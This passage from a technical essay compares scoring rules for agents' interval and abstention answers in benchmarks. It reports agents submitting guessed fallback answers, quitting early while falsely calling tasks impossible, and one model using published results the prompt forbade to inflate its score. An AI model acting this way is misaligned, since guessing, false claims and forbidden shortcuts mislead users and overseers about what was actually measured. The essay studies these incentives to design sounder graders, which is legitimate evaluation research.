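| B, "112 to 130 ms" | 1 ms | 9 ms | 0.11 | passes |
| C, "20 to 700 ms" | 240 ms | 340 ms | 0.71 | passes |
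| D, "100 to 104 ms" | 18 ms | 2 ms | 6.4 | fails |

Stretching the 90% half-widths to 95% would not change any verdict. C passes because its interval contains the reference value. The midpoint of any such interval is no further from the reference value than the half-width, so E_n is always below 1. An interval of "zero to a year" passes for the same reason. The test is the same as the widened comparison that allows for reference error, and it does not penalise width.

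That is less of a problem for a calibration laboratory than for an agent in a benchmark, because the laboratory's customers can see the stated uncertainty and go elsewhere if it is too large.

ISO 13528 (ISO, 2015), the international standard for proficiency tests, describes two related scores. The zeta score has the same form as E_n but uses standard uncertainties, which are about half as large, so its usual limit is 2 instead of 1. The z score ignores the laboratory's stated uncertainty and divides the error by a standard deviation that the organiser chooses. A z score up to 2 is acceptable, one between 2 and 3 brings a warning, and one of 3 or more is unacceptable. If the organiser chose 6 ms for the example command, A and B would each have a z score of 0.17, while D would fail with 3.0 and C with 40.

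*Is the z score sufficient to assess participants' performance in proficiency testing?*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, warns that a laboratory can report a biased result and still get a satisfactory z score. It recommends also assessing the measurement uncertainty, and provides a plot that combines z and zeta scores.

Using both scores would catch C and D, but only because C's midpoint happens to be far from 120 ms. An agent that reported "20 to 220 ms" would have a midpoint of exactly 120 ms and get a perfect zero on all three scores. The grader has to check the stated uncertainty itself to catch that answer. The current edition of the standard, ISO (2022), has a separate clause on evaluating the uncertainties that participants report. The International Atomic Energy Agency also judges accuracy and precision separately. In a 2020 test with 214 laboratories from 58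 countries, it gave a "warning" to results with acceptable accuracy but unacceptable precision.

A grader could flag any interval wider than the answer's intended use allows. It could also flag an interval narrower than the one the grader obtained from many more runs. The grader should examine a flagged interval more closely rather than fail it automatically, since a very narrow interval may be right for a program whose peak memory never changes.

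Laboratories sometimes report that an amount is "less than" some value, and an agent might answer "less than 700 ms". If the grader treats this as "0 to 700 ms", E_n is 0.66 and the answer passes. An example in the ISO standard shows how an organiser can stop uninformative low results from passing. A water sample contains 4.0 µg/L of a regulated substance, and the participants' results have an average of 3.2 µg/L and a standard deviation of 1.1 µg/L. The lower passing limit, three standard deviations below the average, is negative, so a laboratory that found none would pass. The organiser therefore also fails any result below 10% of the known amount, here 0.4 µg/L.

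A timing grader can treat the limit in a "less than" claim as a reported 95% quantile and apply the pinball loss. "Less than 700 ms" then incurs a loss of 29 and "less than 130 ms" a loss of 0.5, which gives the agent a reason to report a tighter limit.

### Setting a maximum width

Suppose the grader accepts an interval only if it contains the reference value and is at most 24 ms wide, the width of a ±10% tolerance band around 120 ms. B passes. C fails because it is too wide, D because it doesn't contain the reference value, and A because it is a single value that doesn't equal the reference.

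The rule doesn't penalise width below the limit, so every agent should widen its interval to the limit, even though the verdicts look sensible apart from A's. The table gives the chance of passing for agents whose beliefs are normally distributed with standard deviation s.

| s | Honest 90% width | Chance of passing if honest | Chance of passing at exactly 24 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 6.6 ms | 90% | almost 100% |
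| 5.5 ms | 18 ms | 90% | 97% |
| 10 ms | 33 ms | 0% | 77% |
| 30 ms | 99 ms | 0% | 31% |

An agent with s = 7.3 ms has an honest 90% interval 24 ms wide, the widest allowed. An agent with s = 7.4 ms knows almost as much, but its honest interval is too wide and always fails. It will trim the ends by a fraction of a millisecond and still be right nearly 90% of the time. The agent with s = 30 ms will trim much more, and claim 90% confidence in an interval it thinks has a 31% chance of being right.

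Once every agent reports an interval 24 ms wide, the widths carry no information. Such an interval contains the reference value exactly when its midpoint is within 12 ms of that value, so the grader is again marking point answers with a tolerance of ±12 ms.

### Charging for width and for a miss

The obvious way to avoid an abrupt jump in the penalty for width is to penalise every millisecond. Let the loss be c for each unit of width, plus 1 if the interval misses. With c = 0.01 per ms, the loss is 0.18 for B and 6.8 for C. The losses for D and A are nearly equal, at 1.04 and 1, although D's error is sixteen times as large as A's, because a miss adds 1 at any distance.

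To find the best report, take an agent with a normal belief of standard deviation s. It should center the interval on its best estimate, since this gives the highest chance of a hit for any width. With half-width h, the expected loss is

2ch + 2 × (1 − Φ(h/s))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Setting the derivative to zero gives

φ(h/s) = c × s

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. Substituting the formula for that curve and solving for h gives

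h = s × √(−2 ln(c × s × √(2π)))

The square root is real and positive only when c × s × √(2π) is less than 1, that is, when s is below 0.399/c. When s is above that limit, extra width adds more to the penalty than to the chance of a hit, even at the center of the belief, so the best report is a point. With c = 0.01 per ms, the limit is 39.9 ms.

| s | Honest 90% half-width | Best half-width | Chance that the best report is a hit | Expected loss, honest | Expected loss, best |
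|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 16.4 ms | 16.6 ms | 90% | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 30 ms | 49.3 ms | 22.7 ms | 55% | 1.09 | 0.90 |
| 40 ms | 65.8 ms | 0 | 0% | 1.42 | 1.00 |

The rule works almost perfectly at s = 10 ms, so a grader who tried it out on well-behaved commands could easily be misled. The best half-width peaks at 24.2 ms, when s is also 24.2 ms. Beyond that point, the less certain an agent is, the narrower the interval that scores best. The least certain agents score best by reporting a single number, which is sure to count as a miss.

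Casella, Hwang and Robert (1993), in *A Paradox in Decision-Theoretic Interval Estimation*, investigated this behaviour for the intervals that statisticians calculate from a sample with unknown spread. *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* (2025) credits James Berger with a version in which always reporting the textbook interval does worse than replacing it with a single point whenever the sample's standard deviation is large enough. This is because a point's penalty is at most 1, while a wide interval's penalty can exceed 1 even if the interval is a hit. With c = 0.01, this happens when the interval is wider than 100 ms. For 40 runs, the textbook 90% interval becomes that wide when the standard deviation exceeds about 188 ms.

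Askanazi and colleagues work out when a point scores better than the honest interval under a normal belief with standard deviation s. At 90%, the honest interval scores better only if c, the penalty per unit of width, is below 0.274/s. A grader can therefore choose a c that favours the honest interval when s = 10 ms, but the same c will favour the point once a command is noisy enough.

There are several ways to repair the rule, and each has a cost. Casella and colleagues suggest a different loss, in which the charge for width levels off. One version of theirs charges

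width / (width + λ)

which never reaches 1. With λ = 100 ms, the best half-widths for the three agents in the table are about 20, 57 and 77 ms, and their coverage is between 94% and 96%. The uncertain agents no longer collapse to a point. But any hit now costs less than any miss. C loses 0.87 and A loses 1, so "20 to 700 ms" beats an answer that is 1 ms out, and so would "zero to a year". Askanazi and colleagues add that nobody has found a formula of this kind that lets a researcher state a desired trade-off between width and coverage in a consistent way.

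Askanazi and colleagues also list a 2015 rule by Schlag and van der Weele that multiplies by a width term instead of adding one. A miss scores 0, and a hit scores (1 − w/R)^k, where w is the interval's width, R is the largest possible range, and the grader chooses k. A single-point interval scores 0 unless it is exactly right, so agents have no incentive to report one. With R = 1 second and k = 1, though, the best interval has 99% coverage for s = 10 ms and 96% for s = 40 ms. The grader would need a different k for each agent to get 90% coverage from both.

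*Note on a paradox in decision-theoretic interval estimation* (Kabaila, 2012) removes the paradox by dividing the width by the true standard deviation of the data. In the formula above, c × s is then the same for every agent, and the best report is again the textbook interval. Kabaila proves this for the mean of normally distributed data but advises against using such a loss more widely, because expected width and coverage are too different to combine in a simple sum. Kabaila prefers to require the nominal coverage in every case and then minimise the average width.

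A statistician designing a method can follow that advice because they can calculate the method's coverage. A grader sees only hits and misses on a limited number of tasks and doesn't know an individual agent's s, so neither the advice nor the corrected loss helps much in marking answers.

### Measuring overlap with a reference range

Some graders use an interval as the reference answer instead of a single value. In *TriPhysBench*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) ask vision-language models 410 physics questions about 200 videos, such as how much kinetic energy a moving hand has. The reference answer is an interval for 158 questions, and the prompt lets the model answer these with a single value or an interval.

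A predicted interval gets half its score from overlap and half from the position of its midpoint:

score = 0.5 × (length of overlap / length from the lowest end to the highest end)

plus 0.5 × (1 − distance between midpoints / width of the reference range)

The second bracket counts as zero if it would be negative. Two exceptions matter more than the formula. A predicted interval or point that lies entirely within the reference range gets full marks. A point outside the range gets about 0.5 next to the boundary and less further away. Sun and colleagues give these scores for a reference range of 8.54 to 12.26 millijoules.

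| Prediction | Score |
|---|---|
| 9 to 12 | 1.000 |
| 10 to 14 | 0.492 |
| 7 to 9 | 0.221 |
| 13 to 15 | 0.016 |
| 10.0 | 1.000 |
| 12.27 | 0.497 |
| 8.0 | 0.244 |
| 13.0 | 0.186 |

The interval "9 to 12" and the point "10.0" get the same score, so a model gains nothing by stating its uncertainty and can lose much of its score. Under the formula, the narrow interval "12.2 to 12.3" crosses the upper boundary and scores only 0.26, while the point 12.25 scores 1 and the point 12.27, which is outside the range, scores 0.50.

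Suppose the reference range in the timing example is 5% either side of the grader's median, or 114 to 126 ms. A then scores 1, B 0.79, C 0.01 and D 0. The overlap rule handles C well, but it ranks A above B. If B's interval reflects what its agent believes, the agent can expect to score about 0.58 with an interval like "112 to 130" and about 0.79 with the bare midpoint, so it has an incentive not to report its uncertainty.

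This is a reasonable way to mark some questions in TriPhysBench. Its reference ranges come from things like the possible friction coefficients of a surface, and any value in the range may be as good as another, so these questions test whether the model can find a plausible value. The formula is a problem when a grader uses it to test stated uncertainty, because the width of the reference range then determines how wide an answer may be. An agent that made five runs should report a different width from one that made five hundred, but the formula compares both with the same 12 ms.

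### Multiplying average width by a coverage penalty

Engineers who forecast wind power and electricity demand often use the *coverage width-based criterion*, or CWC. *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration* (2025) traces it to a 2011 paper by Khosravi and colleagues. It grades a whole set of intervals at once, and lower is better:

CWC = W if coverage reaches the nominal level

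CWC = W × (1 + e^(η × (nominal level − coverage))) if it doesn't

W is the average width divided by the range of the reference values, and η sets how fast the penalty grows. *Practical Global and Local Bounds in Gaussian Process Regression via Chaining* (2025) uses the CWC as its primary measure, with η = 50. With that η and a nominal level of 90%, coverage of 85% multiplies the average width by 13.

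The exponential part of the penalty equals 1 at the nominal level, so the score at least doubles as soon as coverage falls short. With 200 tasks, an agent with 180 hits incurs no penalty, while an agent with 179 hits has its average width multiplied by 2.3. An honest agent aiming for 90% coverage gets 179 hits or fewer about 44% of the time. To reduce that risk to 5%, it would have to aim for about 93% coverage.

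The jump can also reverse a sensible ranking. If the agent with 179 hits has intervals that average 10 ms wide and the agent with 180 hits has intervals that average 20 ms wide, the second gets the better CWC. *Deep interval prediction model with gradient descend optimization method* (2019) gives a similar example, in which the intervals that should rank higher have about the same coverage but are much narrower.

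A worse problem is that CWC multiplies the penalty by the width W. An agent that gives only point answers has W = 0, so its CWC is zero, the best possible score, even if it answers "1 ms" to every question. The 2019 paper adds a small constant to keep the score from vanishing.

Pinson and Tastu (2014), in *Discussion of “Prediction intervals for short-term wind farm generation forecasts”*, show that the CWC can favour the worse forecaster even when coverage is exactly right. Their example is a quantity between 0 and 1 with density 12(x − ½)², which usually falls near one of the two ends. The correct equal-tailed 90% interval is 0.017 to 0.983. It has 90% coverage, so its CWC is its width, 0.966. A rival forecaster reports "0 to 1" nine times out of ten and the single value 0.5 otherwise. This also gives 90% coverage but an average width of 0.9, so the rival gets the better CWC with forecasts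 that contain no information beyond the limits of the scale.

Some researchers use the root mean square of the widths instead of the average, which penalises intervals whose widths vary a lot. The rival in this example would then score 0.949 and still win. The interval score is 0.98 for the correct intervals and 1.65 for the rival, whose point answers miss by 0.375 on average.

A timing agent can improve its CWC by more than this. Suppose its belief has a standard deviation of 2 ms for 95 of 100 commands and 100 ms for the other five. The 90% intervals that match these beliefs have an average width of 22.7 ms. If the agent instead reports single values for the five noisy commands and widens the other intervals to 94.7% coverage, its expected overall coverage is still 90%, but the average width falls to 7.4 ms. The CWC improves by a factor of three, while the average interval score worsens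 from 28 to 88 ms.

This is the same paradox that a penalty per millisecond creates. As in Gneiting and Raftery's simulation, a forecaster gets the smallest average width for a given coverage by reporting single points instead of intervals where the uncertainty is greatest.

Khosravi and Nahavandi (2014) replied in the same issue of the journal, in *Closure to the Discussion of “Prediction Intervals for Short-Term Wind Farm Generation Forecasts”*, but the counterexample is simple arithmetic, and the CWC is not a proper scoring rule. Researchers still use it. *Nonlinear Modal Interval Regression for Bivariate Data Analysis* (2026) uses a modified version to pick one setting of its own method from a fixed list, with η = 20 chosen so that a model with slightly low coverage could still win if its intervals were much shorter. No forecaster is trying to exploit the score there, so the danger is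 smaller, but the criterion can still pick a setting that puts the narrow intervals in the wrong places.

Adding the two parts instead of multiplying them avoids the perfect score for zero width, but not the other problems. *Cross-World Assumption and Refining Prediction Intervals for Individual Treatment Effects* (2025) uses

(width − smallest width) / (largest width − smallest width) + (2/α) × |coverage − nominal level|

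where the smallest and largest widths are those of the methods under comparison. The factor 2/α makes it look like the interval score, but it multiplies a coverage error here and not a distance. The result also depends on who else takes part. Suppose one agent has 90% coverage with an average width of 20 ms, and another has 87% with 10 ms. Between the two of them, the first scores 1 and the second 0.6, so the second wins. Now a third agent joins with an average width of 110 ms. The first agent's score drops to 0.1, the second's stays at 0.6, and the first wins, though neither has changed an answer.

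Askanazi and colleagues consider a gentler version that adds a penalty only when coverage falls below the nominal level. They suggest comparing the logarithms of widths to make the penalty easier to choose. For a normal belief at 95%, giving up one percentage point of coverage shortens the interval by about 4%, so the penalty per point has to be larger than that. They concede that an agent who knew about the logarithm would report intervals of zero width.

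### What each rule teaches an uncertain agent

These rules differ most clearly from the interval score when an agent's uncertainty grows. The table gives the best report for agents with normal beliefs, using the same settings as before. The CWC entries apply to an agent that answers every task in the same way.

| Rule | s = 10 ms | s = 30 ms | s = 40 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| E_n | as wide as possible | as wide as possible | as wide as possible |
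| Maximum width of 24 ms | ±12 ms | ±12 ms | ±12 ms |
| 0.01 per ms, plus 1 for a miss | ±17 ms | ±23 ms | point |
| Overlap with a 12 ms range | point | point | point |
| CWC | point | point | point |
| Interval score | ±16 ms | ±49 ms | ±66 ms |

Only the interval score keeps the width in proportion to the uncertainty, because it penalises a miss by its distance from the interval. When s doubles, both the widths and the distances of the misses double, so the balance between the two penalties doesn't change. With a flat penalty for a miss, the penalty for width grows with s while the penalty for a miss stays the same.

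A grader might still feel that the interval score is too lenient on wide answers and add a surcharge. If the surcharge is k times the width, the lower end's condition from the earlier proof becomes

(2/α) × F(l) = 1 + k

so the best lower end moves from the α/2 quantile to the α(1 + k)/2 quantile, and the upper end moves in to match. Doubling the charge for width, with k = 1, turns the best 90% interval into an 80% interval. The agent would be right to report it, and the grader would then find that its "90%" intervals contain the reference value 80% of the time and call it overconfident. A surcharge on width is really a change of nominal level, and a grader who wants narrower intervals should ask for 80% intervals openly.

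### When a simple limit is good enough

A maximum width does little harm if honest answers never come near it. A grader could reject any interval whose upper end is more than ten times its lower end. This would reject C, whose ends differ by a factor of 35, but an honest agent would hit the limit only if the logarithm of its estimate had a standard deviation of at least 0.7. An agent that has run the command even a few times will rarely be that unsure. The interval score already penalises C heavily, so the limit is mainly useful for clearly labelling answers that look as if nobody measured anything. If the lower end can be zero, the limit has to be an absolute width in milliseconds or megabytes instead of a ratio.

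A tighter limit makes sense when the user has a real threshold. Someone choosing between two settings that differ by 30 ms may have no use for an interval wider than 24 ms. The question should then include that limit, and answers that meet it should be graded with the interval score, so that agents with precise measurements have no reason to widen their intervals to 24 ms.

Agents whose honest intervals are slightly wider than the limit will still narrow them to fit. Suppose the limit is 24 ms and any wider interval scores a fixed 100 ms. An agent with s = 10 ms expects to score 46 if it trims its interval to 24 ms, only slightly worse than the 41 it would expect from its honest interval without the limit. An agent with s = 30 ms would expect 300 from such a narrow interval, so it is better off accepting the 100. Only agents with s between about 7 and 15 ms have a reason to trim, whereas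 a plain pass or fail rule would give every agent one.

It also matters whether agents know the rule or can learn it. In a one-off test with unannounced scoring, a crude limit may sort the answers reasonably well, because nobody has adjusted to it. If the same limit were used as a reward in training, agents would learn to report many intervals that barely meet it, such as 24 ms.

The number itself should depend on what the answer will be used for, not on the widths that other agents report. ISO warns of the equivalent mistake in proficiency tests. If the organiser takes the standard deviation from the participants' own results, roughly the same share of them will pass each time, so generally poor work goes unnoticed and some participants get poor scores even when the work is generally good. In one ISO example, laboratories count the threads in a fabric, and errors of less than 4 threads per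 centimetre don't matter. When the participants agree closely, the organiser keeps the standard deviation at or above 1.3 threads per centimetre, so that harmless errors stay below a z score of 3, which counts as unacceptable.

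## How much credit should "cannot measure reliably here" earn?

The interval score has no input for answer E, "cannot measure reliably here", so the grader has to choose a score for it. Most benchmark designers have chosen zero, often without discussing it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) reviewed ten influential language model benchmarks in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* and found only one that gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty.

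### What a tolerance band pays for a guess

*ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) has agents reproduce 111 results from 20 astrophysics papers. Each paper's authors supplied a tolerance for each value, and a task earns credit only if all its values are within tolerance. Some tasks also require the endpoints of a 90% interval, but the grader treats these as further values to reproduce, not as a measure of the agent's own uncertainty.

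Under the prompt's rules, agents must not guess and must return "None" for anything they can't compute. But "None" earns the same as a wrong number, so guessing can raise an agent's score and can't lower it. In early runs, experts who read the logs found agents submitting "best-guess fallback" answers.

*TxBench-PP* (Le, Ramasamy and colleagues, 2026) uses numerical tolerances to grade some of its 100 questions about drug-discovery data. Its grader counts a missing field or an unreadable answer as a failure, so an abstention scores the same as a crash.

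Suppose a guess passes if it falls within a band of plus or minus 10%, and that it is right on average with normally distributed error. If the error has a relative standard deviation of 5%, the guess passes 95% of the time. At 10% it passes 68% of the time, at 20% it passes 38%, and at 40% it still passes 20%. An abstention worth zero therefore scores lower on average than any of these guesses, including the last, which is usually wrong by more than a quarter.

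Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that if every answer scores 1 or 0 and abstaining scores 0, abstaining is never the best choice, because some answer always has a chance of being right.

Ye and colleagues tested how often models could guess the answers in their benchmark by removing the tools for running code and requiring a best guess for every task. Depending on the model, 2% to 8% of the guesses were correct. The best agent with tools scored 22%, so guessing can't explain most of its result, but o3 scored about 8% without tools and only 16% with them. Ye and colleagues attribute the correct guesses to memorised papers, and saw no evidence of guessing in their final runs. A timing grader could run the same baseline by asking for the figures before giving the agent access to the machine.

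### A penalty for errors is a reward for abstaining

One way to make abstention worthwhile is to subtract L points for a wrong answer, with 1 point for a correct one and 0 for an abstention. An agent with probability p of being correct then expects

p − L × (1 − p)

from answering, which is positive only if p is above L/(1 + L).

The other way is to give t points for an abstention, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Answering then pays if p is above t. Kalai and colleagues point out that the two rules are equivalent when

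t = L/(1 + L)

We can see why by subtracting t, which they call the correctness threshold, from all three scores. This gives 1 − t for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −t for an error. Dividing by 1 − t turns these into 1, 0 and −t/(1 − t), where the last equals −L. Neither step changes which choice is best or which agent has the higher average.

The table applies two thresholds to the four guessers. It shows what each expects from answering when abstaining scores 0.

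| Relative standard deviation | Chance of passing | L = 1 (t = 0.5) | L = 3 (t = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| 10% | 68% | 0.37 | −0.27 |
| 20% | 38% | −0.23 | −1.47 |
| 40% | 20% | −0.61 | −2.21 |

At t = 0.5, the first two should answer and the others should abstain. At t = 0.75, only the first should answer. The cutoff for answering is a relative standard deviation of 14.8% at t = 0.5 and 8.7% at t = 0.75. Halving the band to plus or minus 5% would halve both cutoffs.

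The equivalence holds only if every question has the same threshold. Suppose one question has t = 0.5 and another has t = 0.9. With penalties, a wrong answer loses 1 point on the first question and 9 on the second. With rewards, an agent that answers wrongly instead of abstaining misses out on 0.5 points on the first and 0.9 on the second. The penalty version gives the second question far more weight, so the two versions can rank agents differently.

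### An abstention as a fixed interval score

When agents report intervals, the grader can give every abstention a fixed interval score, the abstention charge. *Regression with reject option and application to kNN* (Denis, Hebiri and Zaoui, 2020) studies the same arrangement for predictions scored by squared error, and shows that the best rule is to abstain when the variance of the outcome is above the charge. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) extends this to a charge that differs from case to case. It also gives the older version for right-or-wrong answers, Chow's rule, which is the correctness threshold again: abstain when the probability of being correct is at most 1 minus the charge.

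For the interval score, the calculation uses the expected score of an honest interval. Let s be the standard deviation of the agent's belief about the logarithm of the reference value, which is roughly its relative uncertainty. With a bell-shaped belief, an honest 90% interval has an expected logarithmic score of 4.13 × s. Abstaining is therefore better when

4.13 × s > charge

or s > charge/4.13. To make agents abstain above a relative uncertainty of 20%, the grader sets the charge at 4.13 × 0.2, or 0.825 before rounding.

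At that limit, an agent whose best estimate is 120 ms would report "86 to 167 ms". In the running example, E now scores 0.825, which is worse than A (0.166) and B (0.149) but better than D (2.90) and C (3.56).

The penalty for abstaining depends on neither the report nor the reference value, so it doesn't affect which interval is best for an agent that decides to answer. Unlike a cap on the score, it doesn't reward gambling on a narrow interval, because an agent that abstains gives up the chance of a good score before it knows the outcome. Abstentions have to stay in the average, or agents could skip difficult tasks without penalty.

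In *Soft (Gaussian CDE) regression models and loss functions*, a 2012 paper on predictions with a reject option, the best policy is always to abstain if abstaining carries no penalty, and never to abstain if the penalty is infinite. A penalty on the logarithmic scale can be the same for times, rates and memory, whereas a penalty in milliseconds would need a new value for each command.

All this assumes that the agent knows its own uncertainty. Suppose its errors have a standard deviation of 40%, but it believes the figure is 10%. It expects a score of 0.41, so it answers with an interval that is far too narrow. Its actual expected score is about 4.0, nearly five times the charge. The agent can avoid this larger penalty only if it recognises how uncertain it is.

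### Luck on a single task

An agent could also ignore its uncertainty and give a single number. Its average distance from the reference value is then 0.80 × s, and each unit of distance adds 20 to the score, so its expected score is 15.96 × s, about 3.9 times that of the honest interval.

On a single task, though, the confident number sometimes scores better than the honest interval. The interval's width is 3.29 × s, so the number scores better when 20 times its error is less than that, meaning the error is below 0.16 × s. If errors are normally distributed, this happens about 13% of the time, however uncertain the agent is.

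The next table compares both kinds of answer with an abstention at a charge of 0.825.

| Relative uncertainty | Expected score, honest interval | Expected score, point answer | Chance that the point beats abstaining on one task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.21 | 0.80 | 59% |
| 10% | 0.41 | 1.60 | 32% |
| 20% | 0.83 | 3.19 | 16% |
| 40% | 1.65 | 6.38 | 8% |

An agent that gives only a single number should abstain once its uncertainty exceeds about 5%, while one that gives intervals can keep answering up to 20%.

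No scoring rule based on a single answer can remove this luck. If one agent measures carefully and reports "121 ms", and another makes up the same figure, both must get the same score because the report and the reference value are the same. Asking for an interval doesn't change this, because an agent can also make up "112 to 130 ms".

One correct answer is also weak evidence that an agent measured anything. Suppose a grader thinks an agent is equally likely to have measured, with a typical error of 5%, or guessed, with a typical error of 20%. If answers within 10% of the reference pass, a measurement passes 95% of the time and a guess 38%. A pass then raises the probability that the agent measured from 50% to 71%. Even an exact match with the reference would raise it only to 80%, because exact matches are four times as likely with the smaller error.

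If the errors are independent, averaging scores over even a few tasks makes it much less likely that the confident numbers will outscore the honest intervals. For equally difficult tasks, this happens 13% of the time with one task, about 3% with two and about 0.1% with five.

Repeating one task helps less, because the agent may give the same guess each time. If it guessed afresh, a guess that passes 38% of the time would pass three times in a row in 6% of cases, but if it always gave the same remembered figure, it would pass all three 38% of the time. Le and colleagues run every task three times, but calculate their confidence intervals from the 100 task averages because attempts at the same task aren't independent. Their best system passed 59.3% of its attempts, but got all three right on only 41 of the 100 tasks.

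The other way to find lucky answers is to look at how the agent got them. Ye and colleagues report that language models reading the logs easily caught most cases of cheating, especially guessed answers, and recommend penalising it. Le and colleagues had people review failed runs, but only after grading and to diagnose errors, so the reviews didn't affect the scores.

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) deliberately penalises some correct answers. It tested three commercial systems that answer questions from a collection of documents. A correct answer scored 1 point, a wrong one lost 4 and an abstention scored 0, so answering raised the expected score only above 80% confidence. The documents did not contain the answers to 18 of the 1,000 questions, called "canaries", and any answer to one of these lost 4 points even if it was correct.

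The three systems answered 74 of 162 canary trials, and 45 of those answers were factually correct. An accuracy score would have counted all 45 as successes, though the documents supported none of them. The authors work for the company behind one of the systems, and 18 questions is a small sample, but the example shows how a grader can detect correct answers that lack support. For performance measurements, the simplest equivalent is to check that the agent ran the command it claims to have timed.

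### No credit, because the task was to measure

The best argument for giving an abstention no credit is that many agents give up too soon. Ye and colleagues found that agents often stopped early and wrongly claimed that a task was impossible or needed too much computing power. This was most common with o3 and o4-mini. They had up to six hours, but their median running times were five and two minutes, compared with 40 minutes for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the best-scoring model.

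A reward for declining could make this worse. With t = 0.5, an agent that declined every task would average 0.5 and rank above Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which scored 22% on ReplicationBench and completed 88% of the tasks. Even with half a point for each task it didn't complete, Claude 4.5 Sonnet would reach only 0.28.

The option to abstain also reduces the benefit of careful work. Suppose an agent can reduce its uncertainty from 40% to 5% by making more runs. If it has to give an interval, the extra runs improve its expected score from 1.65 to 0.21, a gain of 1.44. If it can abstain for a penalty of 0.825, the gain is only 0.62.

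The main reply is that a score of zero doesn't stop agents from giving up. The agents in ReplicationBench stopped early even though they got nothing for it. Zero credit instead encourages an agent that has given up to invent a number, which is harder for the user to recognise than an honest refusal. Telling agents not to do this may not be enough. When Ye and colleagues left the published results in the ReplicationBench papers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 19% to 46% in a single run, although the prompt forbade agents to use those results.

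Zero credit is easiest to defend when the grader has shown that the measurement is possible on the agent's own machine, because "cannot measure reliably here" is then false. If the grader has instead shown that it is impossible, abstaining is correct and should get full marks. TxBench-PP includes a comparable task, in which the right decision is to advance none of the drug candidates, and its pass rate was 36%. In most cases, the grader will have to check the agent's reasons.

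### Partial credit for every abstention

A fixed reward between 0 and 1 for giving no answer ranks a correct answer first, no answer second and a wrong answer last, an order most people would accept. Kalai and colleagues note that OpenAI's published guidelines for its models use the same order. A single number is also easy to explain to an agent before it starts.

In their example, o4-mini answered 20.6% of 4,326 short factual questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. o4-mini ranks first on accuracy, despite making nearly four times as many errors. With half a point for each abstention, o4-mini would average 0.22 and GPT-5-mini 0.48.

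Any t between 0 and 1 satisfies the order, but the choice of t changes what agents should do. The guesser with a 10% error should answer at t = 0.5 and abstain at t = 0.75. Half a point also means something different with a 5% band than with a 10% band. With half a point for abstaining, declining all 4,326 questions would have scored higher than both models.

Denis and colleagues make a similar objection to fixed penalties for abstaining, which they say are difficult to interpret and give no control over how often the predictor abstains. They propose limiting the abstention rate instead. If an agent may abstain on up to 25% of its tasks, it should skip the ones where it is least certain. This makes sense if a person has time to handle only a certain number of the skipped cases. In a benchmark, however, the limit could force an agent to guess on most tasks if the whole machine is unreliable,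 and would let it skip a quarter of them if every task is easy. The agent would also need to see all the tasks before deciding which to skip.

### Credit set by the cost of a wrong number

In the third position, the credit depends on what happens after the agent abstains. *When No-Rejection Learning is Consistent for Regression with Rejection* (2023) describes the usual arrangement, in which a person handles the rejected cases at a fixed cost. For a measurement, handling a rejected case could mean renting a quiet machine and timing the command again.

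Suppose this costs €5 and acting on a wrong number costs €20. An agent that answers with probability p of being correct causes an expected loss of (1 − p) × €20. Abstaining is cheaper when that is more than €5, so the correctness threshold is

t = 1 − 5/20 = 0.75

If a wrong number costs only €10, the threshold falls to 0.5. The best argument for this approach is that it shows where the threshold comes from, but it also allows for differences between tasks. Kalai and colleagues compare a made-up meaning for an acronym with a made-up weight limit for a lift, which could do much more harm.

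For intervals, the grader can set the penalty for "cannot measure reliably here" by deciding how uncertain a figure could be before the user would prefer to have none, then multiplying that limit by 4.13. A limit of 10% gives a penalty of 0.41, and a limit of 50% gives 2.06. Other nominal levels need their own multipliers.

The main objection is that a benchmark often has no particular user, so the costs would have to be invented. Researchers disagree about how serious this problem is. Denis and colleagues find a cost hard to interpret and prefer to fix the abstention rate, while Cheng and colleagues argue that in many real situations a cost is easier to specify than a rate. For performance measurements, Cheng and colleagues' view seems more accurate. Someone who needs a timing can usually say what another hour on a quiet machine would cost, but would have no reason to think that exactly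 a quarter of their questions should go unanswered.

A single threshold also can't distinguish between errors in opposite directions, such as reporting too little memory or too much. The interval score can if its two penalties are unequal, but the charge then needs a new multiplier. The agent has to know the penalties and the charge before it answers, or it can't adjust its decision to them.

### No abstention option, because a wide interval already says it

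An agent that is very uncertain can report a very wide interval. The interval score already makes this the best report, so the grader doesn't need to add a penalty. The agent also can't avoid difficult tasks by giving up.

The best argument for this position is that abstaining withholds useful information. Suppose C's agent believes "20 to 700 ms". Its expected score is about 4.5, so with a penalty of 0.825 for abstaining, it would abstain. Yet from that range the user could have learned that the command won't delay an overnight job. Even an agent with 30% uncertainty would abstain rather than report "73 to 197 ms".

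The main reply is that a wider interval can't convey some failures. If the operating system blocks access to a memory counter, or the command never finishes, the agent may have no measurement to base its quantiles on. It could still write "1 MB to 100 GB", but this wouldn't tell the user that the counter was blocked or that another machine might allow the measurement. A few hopeless tasks could also outweigh an agent's good work on many others.

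The grader could ask for both an interval and a reason. An agent might answer "53 to 273 ms, unreliable because other jobs are using the processor", and the grader would score the interval as usual. This keeps the information an abstention would lose, but the agent still needs some basis for an interval. If the agent can also abstain, a penalty of 2.06 for abstaining would make an honest interval the better choice up to 50% uncertainty, but C's agent would still do better to abstain.

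## Do language models follow a rule that rewards abstention?

A correctness threshold or an abstention penalty determines when an agent can expect a better score from answering than from abstaining, but it only helps if agents act on it. Several research groups have put such a rule in the prompt and counted how often language models then declined to answer.

### When the prompt states the rule

Kalai and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the 4,326 short factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark, with the rule attached to each question. The reward for abstaining was 0, 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9, equivalent to a penalty of 0, 1, 3 or 9 for an error. The models abstained more as the reward for abstaining rose.

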